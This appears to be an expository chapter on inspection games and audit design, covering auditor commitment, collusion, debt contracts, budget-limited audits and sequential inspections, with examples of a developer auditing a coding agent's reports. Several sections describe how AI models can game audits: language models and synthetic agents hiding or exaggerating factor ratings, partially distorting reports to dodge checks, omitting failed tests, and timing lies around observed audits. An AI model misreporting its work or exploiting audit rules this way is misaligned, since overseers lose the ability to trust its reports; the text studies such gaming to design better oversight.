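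Verifiable randomness helps the receiver commit to checking. von Stengel imagines the inspector using a "roulette wheel" whose probabilities the other side can verify, and suggests that a treaty could provide for a public randomisation device. For example, the developer could number the agent's reports and publish a rule for turning the next lottery result into a list of reports to audit. Anyone could then work out which reports the developer should have audited. The lottery has to take place after the agent has reported, or the agent could lie in the reports it knew wouldn't be audited. Even so, the draw can't show that the audits were thorough, and a receiver could save money by doing them carelessly.

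Another way to commit is to remove the temptation to stop auditing. A receiver who has paid for a year of audits in advance, with no refund, saves nothing by cancelling one. Automating the audits has a similar effect because each audit is then cheap and nobody has to decide every month whether to continue.

A receiver that expects many more reports can also rely on its reputation. Suppose it stops auditing in the example with a penalty of 4, and senders take 50 reports to notice. It saves 10 over those 50 reports. If senders then return to the equilibrium without commitment, the receiver loses an extra 0.8 on every later report, so after 13 of them it has lost more than it saved. The temptation to stop auditing is therefore strongest when the relationship is about to end or senders are very slow to notice.

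Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, analyses a single far-sighted, long-lived inspector who faces a changing population of would-be criminals with limited ability to calculate. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also study an inspector who considers how enforcement today will affect crime later.

### Paying someone else to audit

A receiver who can't trust itself to keep auditing can hire an auditor who bears the cost c of each audit and earns a bonus R for every lie exposed. The auditor gains on average from an audit if xR is greater than c, so the lying rate x settles at c/R instead of c/H. In the example with a penalty of 4, a bonus of 10 leaves the lying rate at 10% and a bonus of 100 cuts it to 1%.

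The larger bonus doesn't increase the total the receiver pays in bonuses, because there are fewer lies to find. In both cases the bonuses come to 0.2 per report, just enough to cover the auditor's costs. With a bonus of 100, the receiver loses another 0.08 to lies that get through, for a total of 0.28, which is not far above the 0.2 that a direct commitment would cost. The receiver must still commit to paying the bonus, but a contract can enforce that more easily than it can enforce a promise to keep looking for lies that may not exist.

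However, the auditor should not announce the audit rate. With a bonus of 10, an auditor who committed to slightly more than 20% would deter all lying and lose 0.2 per report, because there would be no bonuses to cover the cost of the audits. If it committed to slightly less than 20%, everyone would lie and the auditor would make a profit of 1.8 per report. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) similarly found that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more offences when the inspector commits first. To avoid this, the receiver can set the rate itself and leave only the checking to the auditor.

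Bonuses may also tempt an auditor to condemn honest reports. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) examines two incentives that Becker and Stigler proposed for police officers, rewards for success and penalties for malfeasance. In its model, minimising theft requires a balance of both. Officers who face little punishment for wrongful arrests investigate poorly, so more innocent people are convicted and deterrence weakens. Raising the penalties from this low level reduces both crime and false convictions. Beyond some point, raising them further still protects the innocent but increases crime.

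An auditor may also collude with the sender. When an audit exposes a lie in the example, the sender stands to lose its gain of 1 and pay a penalty of 4, so it would pay up to 5 for the auditor's silence. A bonus below 5 is not enough to make the auditor refuse. Raising the penalty to 9 would raise the largest bribe the sender would pay to 10, which is another drawback of Becker's heavy penalties.

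A bonus above 5 creates the opposite temptation, which is for the sender to lie so that the auditor can expose the lie and share the bonus. With a bonus of 100, the two would make a joint profit of 95 after the penalty and the cost of the audit. The very large bonus that almost eliminated lying is therefore safe only if the sender and the auditor can't make deals.

Assigning auditors to senders at random and paying auditors from a fund the senders don't control both make such deals harder to arrange. An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, tried both. The receiver can also check the auditor. Jing and Riyanto (2022), in *Crime and Corruption Deterrence*, model an agent who may commit an offence and a monitor who may take a bribe to overlook it. More frequent checks on the monitor make punishment for corruption more likely, and higher pay gives the monitor more to lose.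 Both directly deter the monitor from taking bribes, but they affect the agent only by making an honest monitor more likely. Jing and Riyanto therefore expected them to reduce corruption more than the underlying offence.

### Commitment or judgement

The question of commitment also applies to the receiver's checks on the auditor. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another's work. The Act created a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to oversee the audits of public companies. Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, treat the change as a choice between expert judgement and commitment.

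In their model, an auditor examines a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. The harder the auditor works, the more likely it is to reject a bad project. A stakeholder who would lose money on a bad project can verify the auditor's approval, and more thorough verification costs disproportionately more. Under the judgement regime, which represents peer review, the stakeholder receives a private signal about the project and then decides how thoroughly to verify. Under the commitment regime, which represents public inspection, the stakeholder receives no signal but fixes the level of verification before the auditor starts work.

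The stakeholder prefers judgement only if the signal is informative enough. An informative signal directs verification to the projects that need it. It also makes the auditor work harder, because a bad project that the auditor approves is more likely to be verified.

Commitment becomes relatively more attractive when verification is expensive, because a stakeholder who decides afterwards may be unwilling to pay for it even when something looks wrong. Commitment also becomes relatively more attractive when auditors are easier to motivate. A stakeholder who decides afterwards then expects better audits and verifies less, as in the inspection paradox, while a committed stakeholder verifies more because auditors respond more strongly to verification.

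This table applies the model's equations to an example. Two ratios set the stakeholder's incentive to verify and the auditor's incentive to work. The model requires both ratios to be below 1, and here both are 0.5.

| Regime | Chance that the auditor rejects a bad project | Chance that verification exposes a bad project the auditor approved | Chance that a project is bad and nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
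| Judgement with a useless signal | 6% | 24% | 36% |
| Commitment | 7% | 29% | 33% |
| Judgement with a perfect signal | 12.5% | 50% | 22% |

Commitment helps surprisingly little in this case. It reduces the stakeholder's expected loss from bad projects and verification by less than 1% compared with judgement based on a useless signal, while a perfect signal reduces it by about 20%. Even with both ratios close to 1, commitment saves only about 4%, compared with 80% in the inspection game with a penalty of 4.

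The saving is much larger in the inspection game because the sender stops lying altogether once the audit rate passes the threshold. Gao and colleagues' auditor works only a little harder as verification increases, and some failures always remain. Commitment is therefore likely to be more valuable against deliberate misreports than against false reports caused by carelessness.

Gao and colleagues leave for future work the possibility that firms will review each other leniently. If they do, a peer reviewer's better judgement may be of little use to the stakeholder, because the reviewer may recognise a failure and choose not to report it.

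## Which reports to check

The thresholds so far apply when every report has the same chance of being audited. A receiver can usually do better by letting that chance depend on the report's content, because some reports are more useful to a liar than others. We assume for now that each audit costs c, that audits are always accurate, and that the receiver can commit to a rule.

### Auditing bad news

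Suppose an investor puts money into a café in return for part of its yearly takings, which only the owner can see. The takings are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the investor wants 32 a year on average. A 64% share would provide that, but the owner would gain by understating the takings, so the investor would have to audit every year.

Townsend looked for contracts that avoid most of these audits. In his model, the owner announces each year whether there will be an audit. In years without one, the payment must be the same, because an owner who could choose between several payments would choose the smallest. In years with one, the payment and the cost of the audit must total less than that fixed payment, or the owner would never ask for an audit. Townsend proved, under certain assumptions about audit costs and attitudes to risk, that the best contract calls for an audit exactly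 when the takings fall below some level.

This is a debt contract. The owner owes a fixed sum and pays it in good years. An auditor examines the books only when the owner defaults in a bad year. Townsend also used the result to explain insurance deductibles. Policyholders bear small losses themselves, and the insurer checks only claims for larger ones.

Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, likewise found that the best contract in a simple model of lending is standard debt, where a lender who isn't repaid in full takes everything there is. In the café's case, a debt of 40 brings in 32 a year on average and leads to an audit in 40% of years. If the investor took only half the takings in a default, the debt would have to be about 53 to bring in the same amount, and audits would take place in 53% of years. Taking everything in bad years keeps the debt small, which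 makes defaults rarer. (Townsend's borrower is risk-averse, so the contract may leave the borrower something to live on even after a default.)

### A two-type example

Keeping the owner honest may not require auditing every default. Suppose the café takes in either 20 or 100 a year, with equal chances, and the investor wants 50 a year on average. An annual debt of 80 is enough, since the owner pays 80 in a good year and all 20 in a bad one. If an audit costs 10, auditing every reported bad year costs 5 a year on average.

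An owner who reports a bad year after a good one pays 20 instead of 80, so the gain V is 60. An audit that exposes the lie costs the owner all 100, which is 20 more than the honest payment, so the penalty L is 20. The deterrence threshold is therefore 60/(60 + 20) = 0.75. The investor can audit three quarters of the reported bad years, chosen at random, and spend 3.75 a year instead of 5.

Townsend included a two-outcome example of this kind and called the advantage of random audits a major criticism of his own scheme. He also saw that the advantage could become very large if the borrower had enough to lose. Heavier penalties allow fewer checks, as Becker argued. If the café owner could forfeit another 100 in savings, L would be 120, and auditing a third of reported bad years would be enough.

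### Fewer audits for higher reports

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, extended the analysis to any number of wealth levels. In their model, a receiver demands payment from a sender without knowing how much the sender has. The receiver could be a tax office, or a manager collecting profits from a division. The receiver chooses how much the sender must pay for each report, how likely an audit is, and how much the sender pays after an audit. The sender can't pay more than it has, and the receiver can return a payment but can't add a reward.

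In the schemes that waste no audits, payments rise with reported wealth and the chance of an audit falls. A sender gains by claiming to be poorer than it is and never by claiming to be richer, so auditing the highest report would deter nobody, and the receiver never does it. Audits target low reports, whatever the sender's actual wealth, though this may look like harassment of the poor. A tax office can also compare reports within an occupation or a district, and audit those that are low for a surgeon or for a waiter.

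The next table gives the best scheme for one of their examples, in which half of senders have a wealth of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3. An audit costs the receiver 1.

| Reported wealth | Payment without an audit | Payment after an audit confirms the report | Chance of audit | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | No audits | 0% | 2.2 |

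Senders gain nothing by lying here. A sender who has 3 and reports 2 loses all 3 one time in five and pays 2 otherwise. That averages 2.2, the same as the honest payment. Reporting 1 also costs that sender 2.2 on average.

An honest sender who has 2 pays all of it and gets it back if audited. A flat charge of 1.6 would cost this sender the same on average, but a richer sender claiming to have 2 would then pay only 1.6 when not audited. Charging 2 and refunding honest senders after an audit makes lying more expensive without raising what honest senders pay on average. Honest senders therefore never mind an audit and sometimes prefer one.

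After paying for its audits, the receiver keeps 1.1 per sender. It would keep 1.0 under the best scheme without random audits, and about 1.04 under the best scheme with random audits but no refunds. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from the refunds.

Larger rewards would save a little more. If the receiver could pay honest senders from its own funds, it could cut the audit chance for a report of 2 to 1% and pay 47.5 to each sender whose report an audit confirmed. It would then keep about 1.124. Making the rewards even larger and rarer would bring this amount closer to 1.125, but never to 1.125 itself. Border and Sobel excluded such schemes because senders would at some point stop believing the promise.

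### The audit chance as a formula

Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, restate the theory for wealth that can take any value in a range. Let R(x) be the average payment of an honest sender with wealth x. If this sender claims to have only y, it loses x with probability q and otherwise pays y. The lie doesn't pay if

qx + (1 − q)y ≥ R(x), or q ≥ (R(x) − y)/(x − y).

The receiver has to satisfy this for every x above y, so the audit chance for a report of y is the fraction's largest value. For a report of 1 in the table, the fraction is 0.6 for a sender with 2 and 1.2/2 = 0.6 for a sender with 3.

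The formula assumes that a sender gets no refund without an audit. The receiver prefers to reward honesty with refunds after an audit, because a liar can never collect them. It lowers unaudited senders' payments only when the refund has reached its limit, which is the whole payment plus the funds τ that the receiver can add. The audit chance must then be at least (R(x) − R(y))/(x + τ), so a receiver with more money for rewards needs fewer audits. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that the refund reaches its limit only for reports above some level, and that the audit chance is always the larger of the two values.

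They also show that auditing with certainty is efficient exactly when the contract is debt. In the two-type example, however, the investor audited only 75% of defaults on a debt, because takings could not fall between 20 and 100. When they can, some owners in default have 30 and owe all of it. Such an owner loses nothing more if an audit exposes a false report of 20, so L is 0 and the threshold, V/(V + L), is 1. Random audits therefore work only if the contract leaves senders something to lose.

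Refunds make commitment even harder, because the receiver has to return money as well as pay for an audit that it knows will find nothing. Border and Sobel considered a receiver whose only believable promise was to take everything after an audit. Schemes in which audits are certain rather than random are then among the best available. *Financial Contracts and Enforcement* draws a similar contrast for loans. Random contracts do better than non-random ones if the parties fully commit to the original terms, but simple debt is best if they may renegotiate once the borrower knows how the business has done. Debt may therefore be common partly because few lenders can commit to random contracts.

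### Cautious senders

Cautious senders dislike a refund that depends on an audit because it is a gamble. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, studied risk-averse taxpayers and found that in very general circumstances the best policy is still to audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers found to be honest.

Rewarding honest people who are audited still makes sense when they are risk-averse, because a small gamble costs them very little. Suppose that honest low earners have 50 left after tax and face an audit with probability 1/4. If the tax office leaves them with 53 after an audit and 49 otherwise, they still average 50. Someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of money would pay only about 0.03 to avoid this gamble, but a liar who escapes an audit loses 1. With 80 after an audit and 40 otherwise, the liar loses ten times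 as much, but the cost to the honest person is about eighty times as large, at 2.4. Rewards should therefore be moderate when senders are risk-averse, whereas in Border and Sobel's model the receiver makes them as large as possible.

Border and Sobel's proof that audits become rarer as wealth rises also assumes risk neutrality. They did not know whether the result held for cautious senders, but they showed that reports with higher payments still face fewer audits.

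Insurance has a similar reward. Fagart and Picard (1999), in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, studied policyholders whose risk aversion doesn't depend on wealth. They found that insurers should pay verified claims in full above a deductible and apply an additional deductible to unverified claims. The additional deductible shrinks towards zero as losses become very large.

When senders report repeatedly, their earlier reports matter too. In Ravikumar and Zhang's *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* (2012), taxpayers start with a low income and switch permanently to a high one at a random time. The tax office starts randomly auditing a taxpayer only after they have reported a low income for long enough, because the longer they do so, the more likely it is that their income has risen.

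### When a truthful claim invites an audit

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* analyses what goes wrong when a receiver audits the claims that matter most. In the paper, a language model answers a question and then rates from 0 to 1 how much each factor in the question influenced its answer. In a hiring question, the factors might include a candidate's identity, punctuality and qualifications. A verifier checks a rating by replacing the factor several times and counting how often the answer changes.

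Let z be a factor's true influence, meaning the probability that a replacement changes the answer, and let r be the model's rating. The verifier tries n replacements and subtracts from the model's score the squared difference between r and the share of answers that changed. That share varies by luck, so the expected deduction for a checked factor is

(r − z)² + z(1 − z)/n.

The truthful rating r = z removes the first term. The second term is the loss due to noise, which no rating can change. So the truthful rating has the best expected score if the chance of a check doesn't depend on the ratings.

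Now suppose that the verifier makes b checks and shares them out in proportion to the ratings. Factor j faces a check with probability br<sub>j</sub>/Σr, where Σr is the sum of all the ratings, and the expected score becomes

U = −Σ<sub>j</sub> (br<sub>j</sub>/Σr) × [(r<sub>j</sub> − z<sub>j</sub>)² + z<sub>j</sub>(1 − z<sub>j</sub>)/n].

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the score is never above 0. A model that rates every factor 0 is never checked and scores 0. With two factors that each have an influence of 0.5, three replacements and one check, a truthful report scores −0.083. The model can gain only by hiding both factors, because if it hid just one, the check would move to the other.

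If a factor's influence is exactly 0 or 1, the noise disappears and a truthful report also scores 0. The paper's formal result therefore covers only influences strictly between 0 and 1. But every influence in the paper's hiring example is 0 or 1, so a rational model would have no reason to prefer the predicted silence.

The paper also tests a synthetic agent, a program that searches for the ratings with the best expected score, on 4,000 records of real models answering questions. Under proportional audits, the agent rated 36.9% of factors as 0 although they had some influence, and rated the other 63.1% truthfully. The truthful ratings appear to be mostly 0s for factors with no influence, so the agent may have hidden nearly every factor that had any influence. Some of this could be due to how the program broke ties, since all the factors in the paper's four case studies have an observed influence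 of exactly 0 or 1.

Giving the model a bonus for each rated factor that the verifier checks leads it to exaggerate factors instead of hiding them. If the bonus is g, a factor with no influence that is rated r earns g − r² when checked, which is positive for any rating below the square root of g. With this bonus, the synthetic agent exaggerated 63.1% of factors and hid only 0.4%. Border and Sobel's refund avoids this problem because a sender receives it only if the audit confirms the report, whereas here a slightly false rating still earns most of the bonus.

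### How large a floor

The paper's remedy is the report-independent floor, which spreads a share α of the checks evenly over all factors and allocates the rest in proportion to the ratings. A model that rates everything 0 still faces some checks and loses points for influence it did not report. With a 10% floor, the synthetic agent rated about 98% of factors truthfully under each of three scoring formulas. When the chance of a check didn't depend on the ratings, it rated 100% of them truthfully.

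The floor needed depends on the noise. For the two factors of influence 0.5, staying completely silent loses α/3 points and telling the truth loses 1/12, so the truth does better only if α exceeds 25%. Making nine replacements per check instead of three would lower this threshold to 10%. Adding eight irrelevant factors, with three replacements, would raise it to 62.5%, because most of the floor's checks would then land on factors that have no influence to hide. So a 10% floor isn't always large enough, even though it worked well on these records.

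The paper's theorem about the floor compares telling the truth only with staying completely silent, but hiding just some of the factors can do better than either. One example has a factor, A, that always changes the answer and another, B, that changes it half the time, with one check, three replacements and a 10% floor.

| Ratings | Chance that the verifier checks A | Chance that the verifier checks B | Expected points lost |
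|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: A = 1, B = 0.5 | 65% | 35% | 0.029 |
| Silent: A = 0, B = 0 | 5% | 5% | 0.067 |
| Hiding only B: A = 1, B = 0 | 95% | 5% | 0.017 |

The floor makes silence worse than the truth, consistent with the theorem, but the model does best by admitting A and hiding B. Its rating for A is exact, so nearly all the checks can fall on A without any loss to the model. The floor would have to be above about 18% for the truth to be better than this partial distortion. In the paper's numerical tests, the truth beat partial distortions once the floor reached 10%, but the example shows that this can't be relied on in general.

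Real models might not look for such loopholes, but in the paper, five language models mostly chose silence under proportional audits when shown the expected rewards.

### Following the gain

Both rules use the report to decide whom to audit. Border and Sobel's receiver concentrates audits on low reports, while the proportional rule ignores them. Low reports are the ones that need checking, because a taxpayer with something to hide reports a low income and a model with something to hide reports a low influence.

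The direction reverses when senders want to look deserving. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, consider a principal who divides a good among agents who all want as much as possible. The best rule uses targeted random audits and treats reports above a cutoff separately. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, similarly derive audit rates that rise with the payment claimed.

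A claim's importance to the receiver can be a poor guide to what a sender gains from faking it. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) give an example of a lender who scores applicants by giving equal weight to income, a credential and the assets they report. An applicant who falls short can earn the credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate their income at a cost of 0.3, or invent assets at a cost of 0.2. Faking therefore saves 0.3 on income and 0.4 on assets. If getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted, the lender needs to check 15% of income claims and 20% of asset claims, whereas auditing in proportion to importance would check both at the same rate.

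Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that a lender with limited means may do best to leave some kinds of claim unaudited, if the first few checks would deter too little cheating to justify their cost. But they assume that applicants don't switch to a different kind of lie when the audit rates change. If applicants can switch, an exempt claim becomes the obvious one to fake. Border and Sobel's top report can be exempt only because nobody gains by making it falsely, and a receiver can rarely be that sure of what every sender wants.

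A minimum audit rate for every claim protects against such misjudgements, but a low minimum is enough only where the model gains little by misreporting. In the factor ratings, a model that stays silent avoids only the loss due to noise. The coding agent can gain much more by hiding a failure. The developer's minimum of one audit per hundred reports would by itself deter only lies worth up to about 0.3 points. Claims worth more to the agent, such as "all tests pass", need a higher rate.

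The floor also has to cover what a report leaves out. If the developer chooses items to check from the claims in the report, the agent can avoid a check on a failed test by not mentioning it. The developer can prevent this by choosing from the task's list of tests and files instead.

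## Sharing a fixed number of audits among many reports

With a fixed budget, the chance that the receiver checks any one report depends on how many others need checking. A sender therefore has to guess what the other senders will report before it can tell whether lying would benefit it.

### Two outcomes from one budget

In an example from Das and colleagues, honest low-type senders receive a payment of 1 and honest high-type senders receive 2. We can think of the senders as people applying for a benefit, with either low or high need. A low-need applicant who claims high need receives 2 but loses 4 if audited. If p is the chance that a high claim is audited, lying has an expected payoff of 2 − 4p, which is less than the honest payoff of 1 once p exceeds 1/4.

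Suppose there are 100 applicants, 50 of each type, and the benefits office can do 20 audits and uses them all on high claims.

| Low-need applicants who lie | High claims | Chance of an audit | Expected payoff of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 15 | 65 | 31% | 0.77 |
| 30 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 40 | 90 | 22% | 1.11 |
| 50 | 100 | 20% | 1.20 |

If everyone is honest, the office needs 12.5 audits to reach the threshold, so 20 are enough. If everyone claims high need, it needs more than 25 to make lying unprofitable, so 20 are too few. Universal honesty and universal lying are therefore both stable equilibria. If fewer than 30 applicants lie, each liar would do better to be honest, and if more than 30 lie, the remaining honest applicants would do better to lie.

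The office has much more at stake than the applicants. In the example, an honest low claim is worth 3 to the office and an honest high claim is worth 4, before it pays the applicant, while a false claim is worth nothing. After payments and penalties, the office is left with 200 if everyone is honest and 40 if everyone lies, while the 50 liars gain only 10 in total.

A temporary shortage of auditors could cause lying that continues after the shortage ends. If the budget fell to 10 audits, honest applicants would see that only 20% of high claims were being checked, and lying would spread. Restoring the budget to 20 would not reverse this, because lying is still profitable when 20 audits are spread over 100 high claims. The office would need more than 25 audits until applicants became honest again, and could then go back to 20.

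### Making every lie equally attractive

With more than two possible claims, the office also has to decide how to divide its audits between them. Let pay(k) be the payment for claim k, pen(k) the penalty for making it falsely and u the expected payoff of a lie. Das and colleagues set the audit rate for claim k at

p<sub>k</sub> = (pay(k) − u)/pen(k),

which gives every tempting lie the same expected payoff, u. If one lie were worth less than the others, nobody would tell it, and the office could move some of its audits to a more tempting claim. Applicants are honest if their honest payment is above u.

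Suppose the payments for low, medium and high need are 1, 2 and 3, and the penalties are 3, 4 and 5. Setting u at 1 gives audit rates of 0, 25% and 40%, and rates slightly above these make everyone report honestly. If 50 applicants have low need, 30 medium and 20 high, this requires about 15.5 audits. An office with fewer audits could raise u to just below 2. It would then use about four audits, checking about 20% of high claims and almost no medium ones, but all the low-need applicants would claim medium need. Tolerating some lies can be the best policy even when the office can buy more audits. In the paper's simulations with a price per audit, letting everyone claim the highest type is best when nearly everyone truly has it.

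Das and colleagues also find the budget below which universal lying is always an equilibrium. If all n senders make the highest claim, B audits can give each of them at most a B/n chance of being checked. Even senders of the second-highest type are willing to join in if

B ≤ n × (highest payment − second-highest payment)/(penalty for the highest claim).

This limit is 25 audits in the two-type example and 20 in the three-type example, where 15.5 would be enough to keep honest senders from lying.

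Above the limit, the office can remove the bad equilibrium by making its audit rates depend on the reports. With 26 audits in the two-type example, it could audit 26% of high claims when there are 50 of them, using 13 audits, and keep the other 13 in reserve in case more arrive. Even with 100 high claims, each would have a 26% chance of being audited, so no applicant would gain by lying, whatever the others did, and the office would not need to use the reserve.

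The paper's general rule starts from a target pattern of reports. If there are more of the highest claims than the target allows, the rule moves every audit to them. For any other departure from the target, it audits nobody, so everyone wants to make the highest claim and the unwanted pattern can't last. This works mathematically, but it would be dangerous in an office that had misjudged its applicants. If only 45 of them had high need, instead of the expected 50, the office would respond to their honest reports by stopping all audits. With only two types of applicant, the office can leave out the part of the rule that stops audits.

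The analysis assumes that:

- there are so many senders that no single report changes the audit rates;
- the receiver knows how common each type is and can commit to its rule;
- audits are always accurate, and the budget limits their average number;
- the penalty depends on the claim and not on the truth, is at least as large as the payment, and rises no faster than the payment in proportion;
- when several equilibria are possible, senders settle on the worst one for the receiver.

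The analysis also assumes that everyone who makes the same claim faces the same chance of an audit. If the office can treat applicants differently, it can rule out universal lying with only 20 audits. Suppose it divides the applicants into two groups of 50, each with 25 high-need people. It announces that it will first audit 26% of the high claims from group A, then use the remaining audits to check 26% of those from group B. Even if everyone in group A claimed high need, this would take only 13 audits, so nobody in group A gains by lying. Once group A is honest, its 25 high claims use 6.5 audits on average. That leaves 13.5 for group B, enough to audit 26% of its claims even if all 50 are high. Both groups are then honest and face the same audit rate. However, the scheme works only if group B realizes that group A will be honest.

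### The smallest budget for a given audit rate

Spare audits deter lying, but the receiver must set money aside for them. In *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, Yim (2009) studies the smallest budget a tax office can reserve and still audit each suspicious return with a chosen probability.

One of Yim's examples has six taxpayers, each equally likely to have a high or a low income. Only returns that report a low income are suspicious, and the target audit rate for these is 55%. The table compares three ways of reaching that rate.

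| Rule | Audits the office must reserve | Average audits carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide separately for each suspicious return, with a 55% chance | 6 | 1.95 |
| Audit 55% of the suspicious returns, however many there are | 4 | 1.95 |
| Audit every suspicious return if there are one or two, and a random two if there are more | 2 | 1.95 |

Yim calls the last rule bounded sampling. The chance of an audit is 100% with one or two suspicious returns, 67% with three, 50% with four, 40% with five and 33% with six. A taxpayer considering a lie doesn't know how many other returns will be suspicious, so only the average matters. In the equilibrium of this example, 18% of high earners lie, and the average chance of an audit for a liar is 55%. (Some lying remains because the tax office in this model can't commit to its audits.)

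When there are many taxpayers, the number of suspicious returns is more predictable. Yim shows that bounded sampling then needs a budget barely larger than the smallest that would work under any rule.

These savings make the scheme vulnerable to overload, the problem in the benefits example. If more than 18% of high earners lie, there are more suspicious returns and the average chance of an audit falls below 55%, which makes lying more attractive. If all of them lie, the chance falls to 33%. An office that had reserved four audits, two more than bounded sampling uses, could still check 55% of the returns.

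### Dividing up something scarce

Agencies often use audits when deciding who gets a scarce resource, such as housing or a permit. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) considers an agency that scores people partly on what they report about themselves. In one version, everyone who scores above a threshold receives the resource, and the best policy is to give all suspicious reports the same chance of an audit. A report is suspicious if the person's score might have been below the threshold had they told the truth. Every successful lie brings the same gain, so if audit rates were unequal, people would choose the lie least likely to be audited.

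The policy is simple, but it can be hard to work out whether the budget is large enough for it to keep people honest. The answer depends on how likely other people are to submit suspicious reports, and Estornell and colleagues prove that the general problem is computationally intractable even with two people. The agency can estimate the answer by simulating many random groups of applicants. The simulation covers only the case where one person lies and everyone else is honest, so it can't rule out everyone lying.

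Overload is easier to prevent when the number of winners is fixed, because the agency needs to audit only the winners. With w winners, a false report has no expected gain when B/w is at least V/(V + L), however many people apply. The benefits office could pay at most 50 high claims, chosen at random, and treat the rest as low. Its 20 audits would then cover 40% of the winners even if everybody claimed high need. But if 55 people really had high need, five of them would be refused the high payment.

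Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, study a principal who has more objects to give away than checks it can carry out, such as a government issuing work permits. Giving every permit to the applicants with the strongest claims would tempt weak applicants to lie, because some winners would go unchecked. The best scheme gives some permits to applicants with strong claims and the rest by lottery, so that honest weak applicants also have a chance. Suppose a strong claim wins a permit 90% of the time. If honest weak applicants never win one, the government must check 90% of strong claims to deter lying. If they win 30% of the time through the lottery, it needs to check only 60%.

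The scheme works only if applicants don't know what others have reported. If weak applicants knew that strong claims would use up all the permits, they would expect nothing from the lottery and might as well lie. The government should therefore keep applications private until they are all in.

The rule that Brzustowski and Erlanson derive could help a regulator divide carbon emission permits among firms. A firm that requests less than a cutoff receives the cutoff amount without an audit, and firms that request more enter a pool for random audits. A firm that passes an audit gets exactly what it asked for, and one that fails gets nothing. Firms in the pool that are not audited get less than they asked for.

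Reducing the unaudited allocations makes up for the shortage of audits, because liars then get less even when they aren't checked. The regulator also makes all lies equally attractive, as in the benefits scheme. In an example with two firms and one audit, the cutoff is about 0.16. A request that would receive 0.32 without an audit must therefore have a 50% chance of being audited, so that a liar gets 0.16 on average. Honest firms in the pool do better than liars and are glad to be audited. With many firms, a fixed number of audits becomes equivalent to paying a price for each audit.

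### Inspections over time

When reports arrive one after another, the sender can keep track of how many audits remain. Dresher analysed this problem as a game in which an inspector has m inspections to use over n periods. The other side wants to commit one violation and can count the inspector's visits. An inspection always detects a violation committed in the same period, and detection ends the game.

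Suppose the receiver has one inspection to use over two periods, and the sender's payoff is 1 for a successful violation and −1 for a detected one. We can work backwards from the second period. If the receiver inspects in the first period, it has no inspections left, and the sender can safely violate in the second. If it doesn't, it will certainly inspect in the second, so the sender will stay honest. This gives the sender the following payoffs.

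| | Sender violates in period 1 | Sender waits |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver inspects in period 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Receiver does not inspect in period 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the receiver inspects in the first period with probability p, the sender's expected payoff is 1 − 2p from violating and p from waiting. The receiver does best by setting p = 1/3, which makes both payoffs equal to 1/3.

Now add a third period at the start. If the sender waits and the receiver inspects, the sender can violate safely later and get 1. If the sender waits and the receiver does not inspect, they are left with the two-period game, which is worth 1/3 to the sender. The two choices are equally good when

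1 − 2p = p + (1 − p)/3,

so p = 1/4 and the sender's expected payoff is 1/2. If the receiver doesn't inspect in the first period, it inspects in the second with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third. Its overall chances of inspecting in the three periods are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The next table compares this schedule with three alternatives.

| Schedule | Chances of inspection in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Sender's best expected payoff |
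|---|---|---|
| Always inspect first | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Always inspect last | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Choose a period evenly | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Dresher's solution | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under either predictable schedule, the sender violates in a period without an inspection. Choosing the inspection period at random, with equal probability for each, is better, but the sender can wait for the inspection to pass and then violate, which succeeds two times in three. The receiver therefore has to favour the last period, so that waiting is less likely to succeed. If the sender couldn't see the inspections, equal probabilities would be best for the receiver and would reduce the sender's expected payoff to 1/3.

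A heavier penalty makes it more important to save the inspection for later. If the penalty for being detected is 9 instead of 1, the chances become 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, and the sender's expected payoff falls to 1/6. No finite penalty reduces this payoff to zero, because the receiver must sometimes inspect early, after which the sender is safe.

von Stengel gives a formula for any number of periods and inspections. When a successful violation is worth 1 and detection costs L, let

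S(n, m) = Σ<sub>i=0</sub><sup>m</sup> C(n, i) L<sup>m−i</sup>.

The receiver should inspect in the current period with probability S(n − 1, m − 1)/S(n, m), and a sender planning one violation can expect a payoff of C(n − 1, m)/S(n, m). For three periods, one inspection and L = 1, the inspection probability is 1/4 and the expected payoff is 2/4, as above.

With 200 reports a month and perfect audits, the developer's deterrence threshold is 40 audits. With 40 audits, a coding agent that couldn't see which reports had been audited would gain nothing on average from a lie worth 10 points. By the formula, an agent that could count the audits as they took place would still gain about 1 point.

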